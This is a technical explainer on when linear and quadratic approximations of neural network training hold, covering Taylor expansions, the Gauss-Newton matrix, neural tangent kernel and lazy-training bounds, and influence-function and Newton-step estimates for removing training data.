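# When linear and quadratic approximations of neural network training fail

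## What it means to linearize training

Linearization is a standard method for studying how neural networks learn. A network's output depends in a complicated way on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Linearizing the network means replacing it with an approximation in which each weight contributes separately to the output, in proportion to how much it has changed. A related approximation treats the error that training reduces as a bowl-shaped quadratic function of the weights. Ordinary linear algebra can solve both, and several practical techniques use them: influence functions, which estimate how a model would differ without some of its training data; approximate unlearning, which aims to remove the effect of data without retraining; task arithmetic, which combines abilities by adding weight changes; and model editing, which rewrites single facts in a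 language model.

Each approximation is accurate near the weights where it was computed and wrong far enough away. Researchers can derive how far it stays accurate in some special cases, but for most networks in use they have to measure it.

### Weights, loss and the first-order expansion

A network with weights $\theta$ maps an input $x$ to an output $f(x;\theta)$. In a language model, the input is a piece of text and the output is a score for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A loss function $\ell$ compares the output with the correct answer and gives a number that is small when they match. Squared error is one choice. Language models use cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct token. The training loss $L(\theta)$ is the average of $\ell$ over the training data.

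The gradient of the loss is the vector of its derivatives, one per weight. Gradient descent lowers the loss by taking small steps against the gradient, and the learning rate sets their size. The Jacobian $J$ contains the derivatives of the network's outputs, with one row per output and one column per weight. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, so it describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. Pretraining starts from random weights and uses a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained weights on a smaller, more specific dataset, and often changes them only slightly.

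Now pick some reference weights $\theta_0$ and call the difference $\theta-\theta_0$ the displacement. The first-order Taylor expansion of the network around $\theta_0$ is

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta) = f(x;\theta_0) + J(x)\,(\theta-\theta_0),$$

with the Jacobian taken at $\theta_0$ and held there. This is the linearized model. The gap between $f$ and $f_{\text{lin}}$ at the same weights is the linearization error.

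The linearized model is linear in the weights but usually not in the input, because $J(x)$ can depend on $x$ in as complicated a way as the original network did. A tutorial, *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (2024), reserves "linearized" for models that are linear in their weights and "linear" for networks without activation functions, which are linear in their inputs. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) points out that deep networks without activation functions are not linear in their weights, because they multiply the weights of different layers together.

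### A network with three weights

The smallest useful case is a network of that sort, with three layers and one weight in each. On the input 1 its output is $f = abc$. Set all three weights to 1 and move each of them by $d$. The true output is

$$(1+d)^3 = 1 + 3d + 3d^2 + d^3.$$

The linear expansion keeps $1+3d$, and the quadratic expansion adds $3d^2$.

| Shift of each weight | Linear | Quadratic | True |
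|---|---|---|---|
| $d = 0.1$ | 1.3 | 1.33 | 1.331 |
| $d = 1$ | 4 | 7 | 8 |

Displacement affects the linearization error most. Making the shift ten times larger multiplies the error by about 130, from 0.031 to 4. The quadratic term removes much of this error. At $d=1$ the output changes by seven units, while the linear expansion predicts a change of three and the quadratic expansion a change of six. Higher-order terms also helped in a real network. *Taylorized Training* (2020) compared a four-layer convolutional network, trained to classify small photographs, with its own expansions of order one to four. The linearized version made little progress beyond the initial phase of training, and each higher order followed the real network more closely.

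The same shift in each weight causes a larger error in a deeper network. If $n$ weights start at 1 and each moves by $d$, their product is $(1+d)^n$, while the linear approximation gives $1+nd$. With $d=0.1$ and thirty layers, the true value is about 17.4 and the linear value is 4. All of this error comes from weights in different layers moving together. If only one weight moves, the linear approximation is exact at any distance. Lee and colleagues note that the same holds for full-sized networks when training changes only the last layer, in which case the network and its linearization are identical.

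Taking a new expansion after each small step removes most of the error. Going from 1 to 2 in ten steps of 0.1, with new derivatives at each step, gives about 7.56, compared with 4 for a single expansion. A hundred steps of 0.01 give about 7.96. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar, 2024) builds a model of training on this principle and tests it on a small three-layer network that learned to tell handwritten 3s from 5s. The model's error was orders of magnitude smaller than that of a single expansion at initialization, and it was negligible for small learning rates. The telescoped model needs the gradients at every point of the training path, so it is good for analysing a completed run but can't replace one. Influence estimates and one-shot unlearning updates have to rely on an expansion at a single point.

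### The curvature of the loss

The loss has its own expansion. With $g$ for the gradient at $\theta_0$ and $\Delta$ for the displacement, the second-order version is

$$L(\theta_0+\Delta) \approx L(\theta_0) + g^{\top}\Delta + \tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top} H \Delta .$$

Each eigenvalue of $H$ measures curvature along one direction in weight space. If all the eigenvalues are positive, the quadratic is a bowl, and Newton's method reaches its minimum in one step. A negative eigenvalue means the quadratic curves downward along that direction, so it has no minimum.

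The loss depends on the weights only through the network's outputs. Applying the chain rule twice therefore splits the Hessian into two parts (for a single example, with $f_k$ for the $k$-th output):

$$H = \underbrace{J^{\top}\,(\nabla_f^2\,\ell)\,J}_{\text{Gauss-Newton matrix } G} \;+\; \sum_k \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f_k}\,\nabla_\theta^2 f_k .$$

The Gauss-Newton matrix is the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs, mapped to the weights through the Jacobian. The other term in the Hessian is a sum over outputs, in which each output's second derivatives with respect to the weights are multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to that output.

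A linearized network has no second derivatives with respect to its weights, so the second term of its Hessian is zero. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) describes two ways to get the resulting Gauss-Newton matrix $G$. One is to drop the second term from the original network's Hessian, and the other is to linearize the network first and then differentiate the loss twice. Squared error and cross-entropy are convex functions of the outputs, so they are also convex in the weights when the outputs are linear in the weights. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives the general result that $G$ has no negative eigenvalues whenever the loss is convex in the outputs. In a convex problem every local minimum is a global one, so gradient descent cannot get stuck at a worse one. The full Hessian of a network may still have negative eigenvalues.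 Newton's method on a network may not lower the loss or even converge, and *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (2025) explains that practitioners commonly replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix for this reason.

Convexity makes the problem solvable but doesn't guarantee a good solution, as the three-weight network shows. Suppose it is trained on the squared error $\tfrac12(f-8)^2$, starting with all weights at 1. The true loss reaches zero when every weight is 2. At the start, the Jacobian is $(1,1,1)$, and $G$ is a matrix of ones with eigenvalues 3, 0 and 0. The output is 7 below its target, so the term that Gauss-Newton drops is large, and the full Hessian has eigenvalue $-11$ along the direction in which all three weights grow equally. The full quadratic expansion therefore decreases without bound in the direction that training takes. The Gauss-Newton version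 has a minimum, but in the wrong place. The linearized network reaches 8 when each weight is $10/3$, but the true network outputs about 37 at those weights.

The size of the dropped term depends on how well the network fits the data. At a perfect fit under squared error, the slopes $\partial\ell/\partial f_k$ are zero and the term vanishes. A language model never fits perfectly, because the same text can continue in several ways, but slopes of opposite sign may partly cancel in the average over examples. The zero eigenvalues of $G$ make it impossible to invert, so methods that need an inverse add a positive constant to its diagonal, which is called damping.

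Linearizing the network and making the loss quadratic are also separate steps. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses one approximation that linearizes the network but keeps the cross-entropy loss, and another that also replaces that loss with a quadratic with curvature $G$. The two approximations coincide under squared error but not under cross-entropy, so a quadratic model of a language model can fail even where the linearized network is accurate.

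### The tangent kernel and lazy training

A gradient step on some training examples also changes the network's output on every other input. For a small step with learning rate $\eta$, a network with a single output changes on input $x$ by approximately

$$\Delta f(x) \approx -\eta \sum_i K(x,x_i)\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f(x_i)}, \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta f(x').$$

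The function $K$ is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). For two inputs, it is the inner product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights. If it is large, training on one input strongly changes the output on the other. In the linearized model, $K$ never changes, and the whole course of learning follows from it. In a real network, the gradients depend on the weights, so the kernel changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that it stays constant in the limit of infinitely wide layers.

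*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) named this regime lazy training. The training paths of a network and its linearized model are always close at the beginning, and training is lazy when they remain close until it stops. This requires the loss to fall substantially while the Jacobian, and therefore the kernel, barely changes. In the opposite case, called feature learning, the network's internal representations change substantially and the kernel changes with them.

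Small weight changes do not guarantee lazy training. In the three-weight network, the kernel for the input 1 paired with itself is the squared length of the gradient, $3(1+d)^4$. It rises from 3 at $d=0$ to 4.39 at $d=0.1$, an increase of 46 per cent, while the linear approximation of the output is still within about 2 per cent of the true value. At $d=1$ the kernel is 48. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026), a study of language-model fine-tuning, notes that small parameter changes can in principle rotate the kernel, so weight drift is only indirect evidence of linearity. The study therefore also compares the kernel before and after fine-tuning.

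### Three claims about linearity

Papers on these subjects use "linear" for at least three different claims, and evidence for one of them often passes for evidence for another.

Linearity in the weights is the claim already described: around some reference point, the outputs are close to those of the linearized model.

Linearity in the data weights concerns the end point of training. Each training example has a weight $w_i$, which is 1 when the example is fully present and 0 when it is absent, and the final network weights are a function $\hat\theta(w)$ of the data weights. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) uses this setup. An influence function is the derivative of $\hat\theta$ at full weight. Using it to predict the effect of removing an example assumes that $\hat\theta$ changes nearly linearly as $w_i$ goes from 1 to 0. Using it to predict the effect of removing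 several examples also assumes that their individual effects add up.

A model can be linear in its parameters and still fail this test. Take a model with a single parameter $\theta$, fitted by squared error to two observations, 0 and 1, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. The best fit is $\hat\theta = w_2/(w_1+w_2)$, which is ½ when both weights are 1. The derivative with respect to $w_2$ is then ¼, so the linear prediction for dropping the second observation is ¼, but the correct answer is 0. With $n$ observations, the linear prediction recovers a fraction $(n-1)/n$ of the true change, so the error shrinks as each example matters less. The error arises because $w_2$ appears in the denominator as well as the numerator, and the same problem occurs in every linear regression. *Approximate Data Deletion from Machine Learning Models* (2020) derives a formula in which the factor that scales an example's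 contribution appears in both places. A Newton step on the remaining data's loss uses the curvature left after the removal, and is exact for linear regression.

Training is linear in time if each weight changes at a constant rate. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, found this pattern in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a language model earns reward for answers that a program can check. When they fitted a straight line to each weight's path, the fit explained more than 0.7 of the variance for over 70 per cent of the weights. In supervised fine-tuning of the same base model, it typically explained about 0.4. Similarly, *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) reports that the weight change along its main direction grows almost in proportion to the number of training steps.

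A network whose weights follow straight paths in time is not necessarily linear in those weights. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ all grow at constant speed, the output is a cubic function of time. Linearity in the weights does not imply straight paths either. In Lee and colleagues' closed-form solution for training a linearized network under squared error, the weights approach their final values exponentially, quickly at first and then ever more slowly. Wang and colleagues also have evidence that the straight paths do not come from the weights staying close to their initial values. When they raised the learning rate tenfold, training became less stable and accuracy fell, but the paths remained about as straight.

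The four techniques need different things from this list.

- Influence functions need linearity in the data weights, together with a weight change small enough for a first-order step to translate it into a change in outputs.
- Approximate unlearning needs either a loss that is quadratic near the trained weights, so that one Newton step lands on the retrained model, or outputs that are linear in the weights around the pretrained model, which is the assumption that Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2020), in *Forgetting Outside the Box*, use to compute their one-shot update.
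- Task arithmetic seems to need linearity in the weights, but Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, showed that its actual requirement is weight disentanglement, meaning that one task's weight change affects outputs only on that task's inputs.
- Model editing needs linearity in the weights only within the matrices it changes, where it holds exactly as long as the inputs to the matrix stay fixed.

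Linearity is neither sufficient nor necessary for task arithmetic. In a linearized model, the output changes from two tasks add up, but each task's weight change can still affect the outputs on the other task's inputs. Task arithmetic can also work in a network that responds nonlinearly to a task's weight change, as long as that change affects the outputs only on that task's inputs.

The approximation in model editing comes from assuming that a layer's inputs stay fixed. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) treats a weight matrix as a linear store that maps keys (which encode a subject) to values (what the model recalls about it). The method spreads each edit over several layers. Because changing one layer alters the inputs to all later ones, it recomputes the activations after each layer is edited and before changing the next. This recomputation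 plays the same role as the fresh expansion in the three-weight example.

None of the four techniques requires linearity in time. That kind of linearity matters to people who want to skip training steps by extrapolating from earlier ones.

### Kinds of evidence

A proof can give conditions under which an approximation holds and bound the error under those conditions. For example, *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) bounds the gap between a fine-tuned network and its linearized counterpart when a penalty keeps the weights near their pretrained values. The bound depends on how fast the network's gradients can change near the starting point, which is hard to establish for a large model. If the bound is loose, the actual error could be small or large.

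An expansion can be tested directly by training on it. Meterez and colleagues resume a pretraining run from a checkpoint, train on the expanded loss, and then evaluate the resulting weights in the true network. If the loss matches that of ordinary training, the approximation can replace training over that stretch as far as average loss is concerned, though outputs on particular inputs may still differ. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues use a test that takes less compute. They fine-tune the real network and insert the resulting change in weights into the linearized model. The two tests can give very different results. For the three-weight network with target 8, the second test gives an output of 4, while training the expansion leads to weights at which the true output is 37.

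Influence functions and unlearning methods estimate the result of retraining without the data in question, so retraining tests them directly. This takes a lot of compute because every subset of interest needs its own run, which is why Rubinstein and Hopkins made their comparisons on logistic regression. In large networks, a single retrained model is also a noisy standard, because two runs on identical data end at different weights if their random seeds differ.

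Finally, researchers can apply one weight change, or thousands in succession, and observe how the model behaves on the intended inputs and on other inputs. This test is the closest to actual use, but it is the weakest test of linearity itself, because a technique can work for other reasons. For example, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that task arithmetic succeeds in image-and-text models whose fine-tuning is plainly nonlinear.

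## What can be proved about staying close to the linearized model

Every proof that a network stays near its linearization needs a bound on how fast the Jacobian can change and a bound on how far training moves the weights. Wide layers, large output scales, well-chosen prompts and explicit penalties all keep the weights from moving far.

### The remainder bound

A Jacobian is Lipschitz with constant $L$ in some region if moving the weights a distance $s$ within that region changes it by at most $Ls$. Along the straight line from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_0+\Delta$, the linearization error is exactly

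$$f(\theta_0+\Delta)-f_{\text{lin}}(\theta_0+\Delta)=\int_0^1\big[J(\theta_0+s\Delta)-J(\theta_0)\big]\Delta\,ds .$$

At a fraction $s$ of the way, the bracket has size at most $Ls\|\Delta\|$. Integrating over $s$ gives

$$\|f-f_{\text{lin}}\|\le \tfrac{L}{2}\|\Delta\|^2 .$$

In the three-weight network $f=abc$, $L$ is twice the largest value the weights reach on the line. Moving each weight from 1 to 1.1 gives $L=2.2$ and a squared displacement of 0.03, so the bound is 0.033 and the actual error is 0.031. Moving each weight to 2 gives a bound of 6 and an error of 4. In a large network the bound can be much looser, because $L$ depends on the direction in which the Jacobian changes fastest, and training may never move in that direction.

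An error only matters in comparison with the change that training has to make. Raising a single output by $R$ takes a displacement of roughly $R/\|J\|$, so the bound on the error, as a share of $R$, is about $LR/(2\|J\|^2)$. Chizat and colleagues reach the same ratio, up to the factor of two, by applying their definition of lazy training to a single gradient step. For squared error, this gives the condition

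$$\kappa=\|f(\theta_0)-y\|\,\frac{\|\nabla^2_\theta f(\theta_0)\|}{\|J(\theta_0)\|^2}\ll 1,$$

where $y$ is the target. The three-weight network has $\kappa\approx 4.7$ for a target of 8 and $\kappa\approx 0.07$ for a target of 1.1. The same network at the same weights can therefore be lazy on one task and far from lazy on another. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so training with a large $\kappa$ may still turn out to be lazy.

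### Width and scale

Theorists first showed that the weights hardly need to move in the case of very wide networks. For a network with one hidden layer of $n$ units, Jacot and colleagues multiply the sum over units by $1/\sqrt n$, so each unit has an influence of order $1/\sqrt n$ on the output. A gradient step then moves each unit's activation by about $1/\sqrt n$. These $n$ movements, each weighted by $1/\sqrt n$, all push the output the same way and add up to a change that does not depend on $n$. The output can therefore change during training while each activation, and hence the Jacobian, stays almost constant.

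Their theorem assumes a smooth activation function and a training time that stays fixed as width goes to infinity. *The asymptotic spectrum of the Hessian of DNN throughout training* (2019) credits Arora and colleagues with extending the result to unlimited training time for squared error.

Chizat and colleagues argued that the cause is scale, and that width is only one way to get it. Multiplying any model's output by a constant $\alpha$ multiplies its second derivatives by $\alpha$ and its squared Jacobian by $\alpha^2$, so $\kappa$ falls as $1/\alpha$, provided the initial output stays bounded. The three-weight network shows this effect if its output becomes $\alpha(abc-1)$, which starts at zero, and its target is 7. With $\alpha=1$, the weights that solve the linearized problem give a true output of 36. Changing only $\alpha$, to 100, brings that output to 7.16.

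For a model whose output starts at zero, the gap between the trained network and a separately trained linearized model provably shrinks in proportion to $1/\alpha$ over any fixed training time. This is stronger than the remainder bound, which compares the two functions at the same weights. The constants can grow exponentially with training time, though for squared error they grow only quadratically in the number of steps. A bound that holds for all time requires a strongly convex loss (one whose curvature never falls below some positive value) and a Jacobian of high enough rank to fit any targets on the training data. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, is not strongly convex because its curvature vanishes as the predictions approach certainty, so the all-time bound does not cover it.

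Wide networks can leave the linearized regime if they are scaled differently. In the one-layer case, replacing the factor $1/\sqrt n$ with $1/n$ and raising the learning rate to compensate makes each activation move by an amount that does not shrink with width. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) classifies every way of scaling the weights, their initial variance and the learning rate by powers of $n$, excluding scalings under which activations or outputs blow up or the outputs never change. In each remaining case, training moves the last hidden layer's activations by about $n^{-r}$ for some exponent $r\ge 0$. If $r=0$, the network learns features even at infinite width. If $r>0$, the limit is instead training with a fixed kernel.

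Jacot and colleagues' scaling has $r=1/2$, as does PyTorch's default initialization when the learning rate shrinks as $1/n$ to prevent a blow-up. Yang and Hu's proposal, the maximal update parametrization or μP, has $r=0$ and lets every layer change as much as stability allows. Their classification covers fully connected networks with particular smooth activation functions, trained for a number of steps that doesn't grow with width. Within those limits, it shows that an infinitely wide network can still be far from its linearized model.

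They also show that in any fixed-kernel limit, the hidden features after pretraining are essentially the same as those at random initialization, and fine-tuning from them on a new task with a new output layer works no better than training from scratch, even if fine-tuning adjusts every layer. Pretraining clearly helps language models, so this limit describes it poorly. If fine-tuning is close to linear, there must be another reason.

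### Starting close to the answer

One possible explanation is that a pretrained model already nearly solves the new task, which makes the first factor of $\kappa$ small. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) makes this precise for classification tasks posed as fill-in-the-blank problems. To classify a film review, for example, one adds a prompt such as "This is" followed by a blank, then compares the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". Since the model learned to fill in blanks during pretraining, a good prompt turns the new task into a special case of the pretraining task.

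Their theorem has these conditions:

- The task is "natural" for the pretraining method: on every example, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output goes to zero as the pretrained model gets wider.
- The network's output does not grow without limit as width increases, and fine-tuning is still able to change it.
- The network is a composition of matrix multiplications and coordinate-by-coordinate nonlinear functions of a kind that Yang's earlier theory covers. Transformers, the architecture of most language models, qualify.

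Under these conditions, fine-tuning with the prompt is lazy in the wide limit. A new, randomly initialized output layer breaks the first condition because it gives wrong answers at the start of fine-tuning, no matter how wide the pretrained network is.

Naturalness is a demanding condition because, under cross-entropy, the derivative vanishes only if the model gives the correct label a probability approaching 1. An infinitely wide model must therefore get every example right, with certainty, before any fine-tuning, which is impossible for a task with ambiguous labels. The theorem describes fine-tuning as a small correction to a model that is nearly right. In experiments with a medium-sized model, 8 of 14 tasks behaved this way.

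Malladi and colleagues also extend the kernel to Adam, the optimizer used to train most language models. Early in training with a small learning rate, Adam behaves roughly like a method that uses only the sign of each gradient entry. The corresponding kernel is the inner product of one input's gradient with the signs of the other's. They have no such kernel for later in training, when each update depends on the whole history of gradients.

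Another theorem covers LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains a low-rank addition $BA$. If one factor starts random and the other starts at zero, LoRA's initial gradients are random projections of the full gradients. Random projections approximately preserve inner products if the rank is large enough, so LoRA has nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning. Where full fine-tuning by gradient descent is lazy, LoRA therefore follows nearly the same course, but the theorem does not by itself show that LoRA is lazy.

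### Holding the weights in place

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues drop the assumption about the task and restrict the weights directly. They add a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$ to the squared error, where $\theta_0$ now stands for the pretrained weights, and analyse gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Let $E$ be the size of the pretrained model's error on the new training data, and let $M$ be the Lipschitz constant of the network's outputs with respect to its weights. The data can push the weights away at a speed of at most $2ME$, while the penalty pulls them back at a speed of $\lambda$ times the displacement. Balancing the two gives

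$$\|\theta_t-\theta_0\|\le 2ME\,\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}.$$

The displacement never exceeds $2ME/\lambda$. Without a penalty, the bound becomes $2MEt$ and grows for as long as training continues.

Both Lipschitz constants need only hold within some distance $r$ of the pretrained weights, so the weights must not leave that ball. The threshold is

$$\lambda_0=\frac{2ME}{r}.$$

A penalty at least this strong keeps the weights inside the ball for ever. A weaker one guarantees it only until time $\tfrac1\lambda\ln\frac{1}{1-\lambda/\lambda_0}$.

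Such a guarantee may leave little room for learning. In the three-weight network, suppose the ball extends just to the point where each weight is 1.1, so $r\approx0.17$. For a target of 8, the penalty threshold is about 169, and training with that penalty stops when the output has risen only from 1 to 1.31. For a target of 1.1, the threshold is 2.4 and the output reaches 1.07, nearly three quarters of the way. As with naturalness, the guarantee allows most of the needed learning only when the pretrained model is already close to the target.

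The main result bounds the distance between the outputs of the fine-tuned network and those of a trained linearized model:

$$\|f_{\theta_t}-\bar f_t\|\le b\left(t-\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}\right),\qquad b=2M^2E\left(\frac{4L E}{\lambda}+1\right).$$

Here $\bar f_t$ is the linearized model after training for time $t$, and $L$ is again the Lipschitz constant of the Jacobian. Although the displacement levels off, this bound keeps growing roughly in proportion to training time. Part of the growth comes from penalizing the network but not the linearized model, rather than from nonlinearity. This part, the 1 in the bracket, remains even when the network is exactly linear and $L$ is zero. Penalizing both equally would make the gap zero in that case.

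The bound is also useful only early in training. Neither model's training error ever rises above $E$, so their outputs on the training data never differ by more than $2E$. The bound passes $2E$ by time $1/\lambda+1/M^2$ at the latest, and after that it gives no information.

The bound on the gap also assumes a constant penalty, whereas the method Rahimi Afzal and colleagues recommend switches the penalty off whenever pulling the weights back would raise the training error. In the three-weight network with target 8, every step away from the start lowers the error, so this rule would never apply the penalty. They describe ordinary fine-tuning with no explicit penalty as outside the scope of their analysis.

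### Width-dependent bounds and feature learning

Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, prove a bound that improves with width and requires neither a penalty nor a natural task. They consider a transformer with layers of width $n$, fine-tuned on squared error with a learning rate of order $1/n$ and stopped early. They show that the linearization error is at most a constant times $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors, and that the change in the kernel on the training data shrinks at the same rate. Quadrupling the width therefore roughly halves the bound on the error, but the constant is unspecified, so the result gives no numerical bound for a particular width.

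The proof treats pretraining as lazy too. Sun and Raskutti first show that, in their set-up, the pretrained weights lie within a distance of order $1/\sqrt n$ of the random initial weights. A small ball around the pretrained weights therefore fits inside a slightly larger ball around the initial ones, where the Jacobian is known to change slowly. This removes the difficulty of starting from pretrained weights. But the argument is hard to accept as an explanation of why language models fine-tune well, because it assumes the kind of pretraining that, according to Yang and Hu, learns no useful features in the wide limit.

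However, fine-tuning can be lazy even if pretraining is not. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) divides the network's output by $\gamma_1$ during pretraining and by $\gamma_2$ during fine-tuning, so $1/\gamma$ corresponds to Chizat and colleagues' $\alpha$. Fine-tuning becomes lazy as $\gamma_2$ goes to zero, while a positive $\gamma_1$ lets the network learn features during pretraining. The kernel then stays fixed during fine-tuning but reflects the features learned in pretraining.

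This case has a full solution for a two-layer network without activation functions. Pretraining on unlimited data from a linear rule adds a term to the kernel along the direction of that rule, with strength $\chi=\sqrt{1+\gamma_1^2}-1$. Suppose fine-tuning has half as many examples as input dimensions. Starting from random features then gives a test error of 0.5. Starting from the pretrained features gives 0.22 if the new rule points in the same direction as the old one and $\chi=1$, but 0.5 if the two rules are unrelated. When pretraining data is scarce, the learned features can make fine-tuning worse than starting from random features. In the paper's simulations, letting the features change again during fine-tuning often helps then.

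In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) study what determines whether fine-tuning is lazy in diagonal linear networks, where the coefficient on each input is built from products of two weights. They prove that fine-tuning selects, among all the coefficients $\beta$ that fit the new data, those with the smallest total penalty, where the penalty on input $d$ depends on a number $k_d$. For large $k_d$ the penalty is close to $\beta_d^2/(2\sqrt{k_d})$, as it would be for a fixed kernel. For small $k_d$ it grows almost in proportion to $|\beta_d|$ and favours solutions that use few inputs, a sign of feature learning.

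$k_d$ rises with the coefficient that pretraining learned for that input, which lowers the penalty for using the input again. $k_d$ also depends on the size of the weights before pretraining and on how that size was divided between the layers. Starting with smaller weights in the earlier layer allows fine-tuning both to reuse old features and to refine them. So a choice made before pretraining can determine whether fine-tuning is lazy, even when the two tasks stay the same. The result about the penalty is a theorem, but Anguita and colleagues calculate the test errors with the replica method from statistical physics, which is not rigorous in general.

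### Whether a real model meets the conditions

The Lipschitz constants are the hardest to check, because they are maxima over a region with millions or billions of dimensions. Sampling points in the region gives only a lower bound on each constant. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues estimated Lipschitz ratios at randomly perturbed weights, but they measured how fast outputs change with the inputs, while their theorems need the rate of change with the weights. In a network with the common ReLU activation function, which is zero for negative inputs and has slope 1 for positive ones, the Jacobian jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. No finite $L$ holds over a region that contains such a jump.

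Infinite-width conditions describe a sequence of ever wider models, but a developer usually has only one model. Malladi and colleagues propose comparing two models pretrained identically except for width and checking whether the loss derivative is smaller in the wider one on every example. A task that fails this test is unlikely to be natural, but passing it does not prove that the derivative goes to zero as width grows.

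All these results give sufficient conditions, so a model that fails them may still respond almost linearly. For a particular weight change, computing the linearization error is far easier than bounding it. Automatic differentiation gives the product of the Jacobian and the weight change without storing the Jacobian, using about as much compute as a few runs of the network. The computed error holds only for that weight change and the inputs tested.

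## What can be proved about removing training data

Proofs about lazy training compare a network with its linearized model on the same training data. For influence functions and approximate unlearning, a proof must instead bound the distance between an estimate and the model that retraining without some of the data would produce. Most such proofs cover convex models such as logistic regression, a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy. With some regularization, such a model has a single best fit, which changes smoothly with the data.

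### The influence function and the Newton step

Let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the loss on example $i$, including its share of any regularization penalty, and let $w_i$ be that example's data weight. It is convenient to add up the losses instead of averaging them, which leaves the optimum where it was. At the trained weights $\hat\theta(w)$ the gradient vanishes:

$$\sum_i w_i\,\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta(w)) = 0 .$$

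This is true for every choice of data weights, so the derivative of the left side with respect to any $w_j$ is also zero. Changing $w_j$ affects the sum directly and also through $\hat\theta$. At full weight this gives

$$\nabla\ell_j(\hat\theta) + H\,\frac{\partial\hat\theta}{\partial w_j} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\partial\hat\theta}{\partial w_j} = -H^{-1}\nabla\ell_j(\hat\theta),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the full training loss. Removing the example lowers $w_j$ from 1 to 0, which flips the sign. For a set $T$ of removed examples with total gradient $g_T$, the influence estimate of the retrained weights is

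$$\hat\theta_{\text{IF}} = \hat\theta + H^{-1} g_T .$$

The Newton-step estimate starts from the loss on the remaining examples. All the gradients together cancel at $\hat\theta$, so the remaining examples have gradient $-g_T$ there, and one Newton step leads to

$$\hat\theta_{\text{NS}} = \hat\theta + H_{-T}^{-1}\, g_T ,$$

where $H_{-T}$ is the Hessian of the remaining examples' loss. The two formulas differ only in which Hessian they invert. The influence estimate keeps the curvature of the removed examples, which makes it cheap: a single inverse serves every possible $T$, and the effects of separate examples add up. The Newton step needs a new inverse for each set.

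In least squares the loss is quadratic, so a single Newton step gives exactly the retrained model. In the earlier example with observations 0 and 1, the influence estimate for dropping the second observation was ¼, but the correct answer was 0. Each observation has loss $\tfrac12(\theta-y)^2$, so the second has gradient $-½$ at the best fit of ½. Influence divides this gradient by the full Hessian, which is 2. The Newton step divides it by the Hessian of the remaining data, which is 1, and gives $½-½=0$.

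For a single example in linear or logistic regression, Rubinstein and Hopkins use the fact that the Newton estimate of the change is the influence estimate divided by $1-h$, where $h$ is the example's leverage. Removing the example moves the weights in a certain direction, and $h$ is the example's share of the curvature in that direction. In the two-observation case, $h$ is ½. Without regularization, the leverages of all $n$ examples add up to the number of parameters $d$, so the average is $d/n$. With 1,000 examples, dividing by $1-h$ typically enlarges the estimate by about 1 per cent if there are 10 parameters and by about a factor of ten if there are 900.

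Rubinstein and Hopkins saw this pattern when they shrank a dataset of film reviews. The influence estimate was accurate while examples far outnumbered dimensions, but it underestimated the effect as the two numbers got closer. On another dataset, strong regularization made it accurate again, because most of the curvature then came from the penalty, which removing examples doesn't change. Their rescaled influence function is still additive, because it sums the Newton estimates for single examples, and it stayed close to the true effect in both experiments.

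### Groups of examples

When similar examples are removed together, their leverage adds up. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) shows that the correction factor for removing $k$ identical copies of an example with leverage $h$ is $1/(1-kh)$. If $h=0.01$, the factor is 1.01 for removing one copy, 2 for removing 50, and 10 for removing 90.

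Koh and colleagues also measured the error on real data. They trained logistic regressions on five datasets, including hospital records, spam and handwritten digits. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25 and 25 per cent of the training examples, and retrained without each group. To make the task hard, they chose many of the groups so that their members would push the model the same way, for example by clustering similar examples. Influence ranked the groups well, with a rank correlation between predicted and actual effects of 0.89 to 0.99, but the predicted effects were usually too small, often by a lot. This underestimation was not consistent for groups whose removal was predicted to lower the test loss.

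The Newton step gave results close to those of retraining on most of the datasets tested. So most of the error in the influence estimates came from inverting the wrong Hessian, and little came from the curvature changing as the weights moved.

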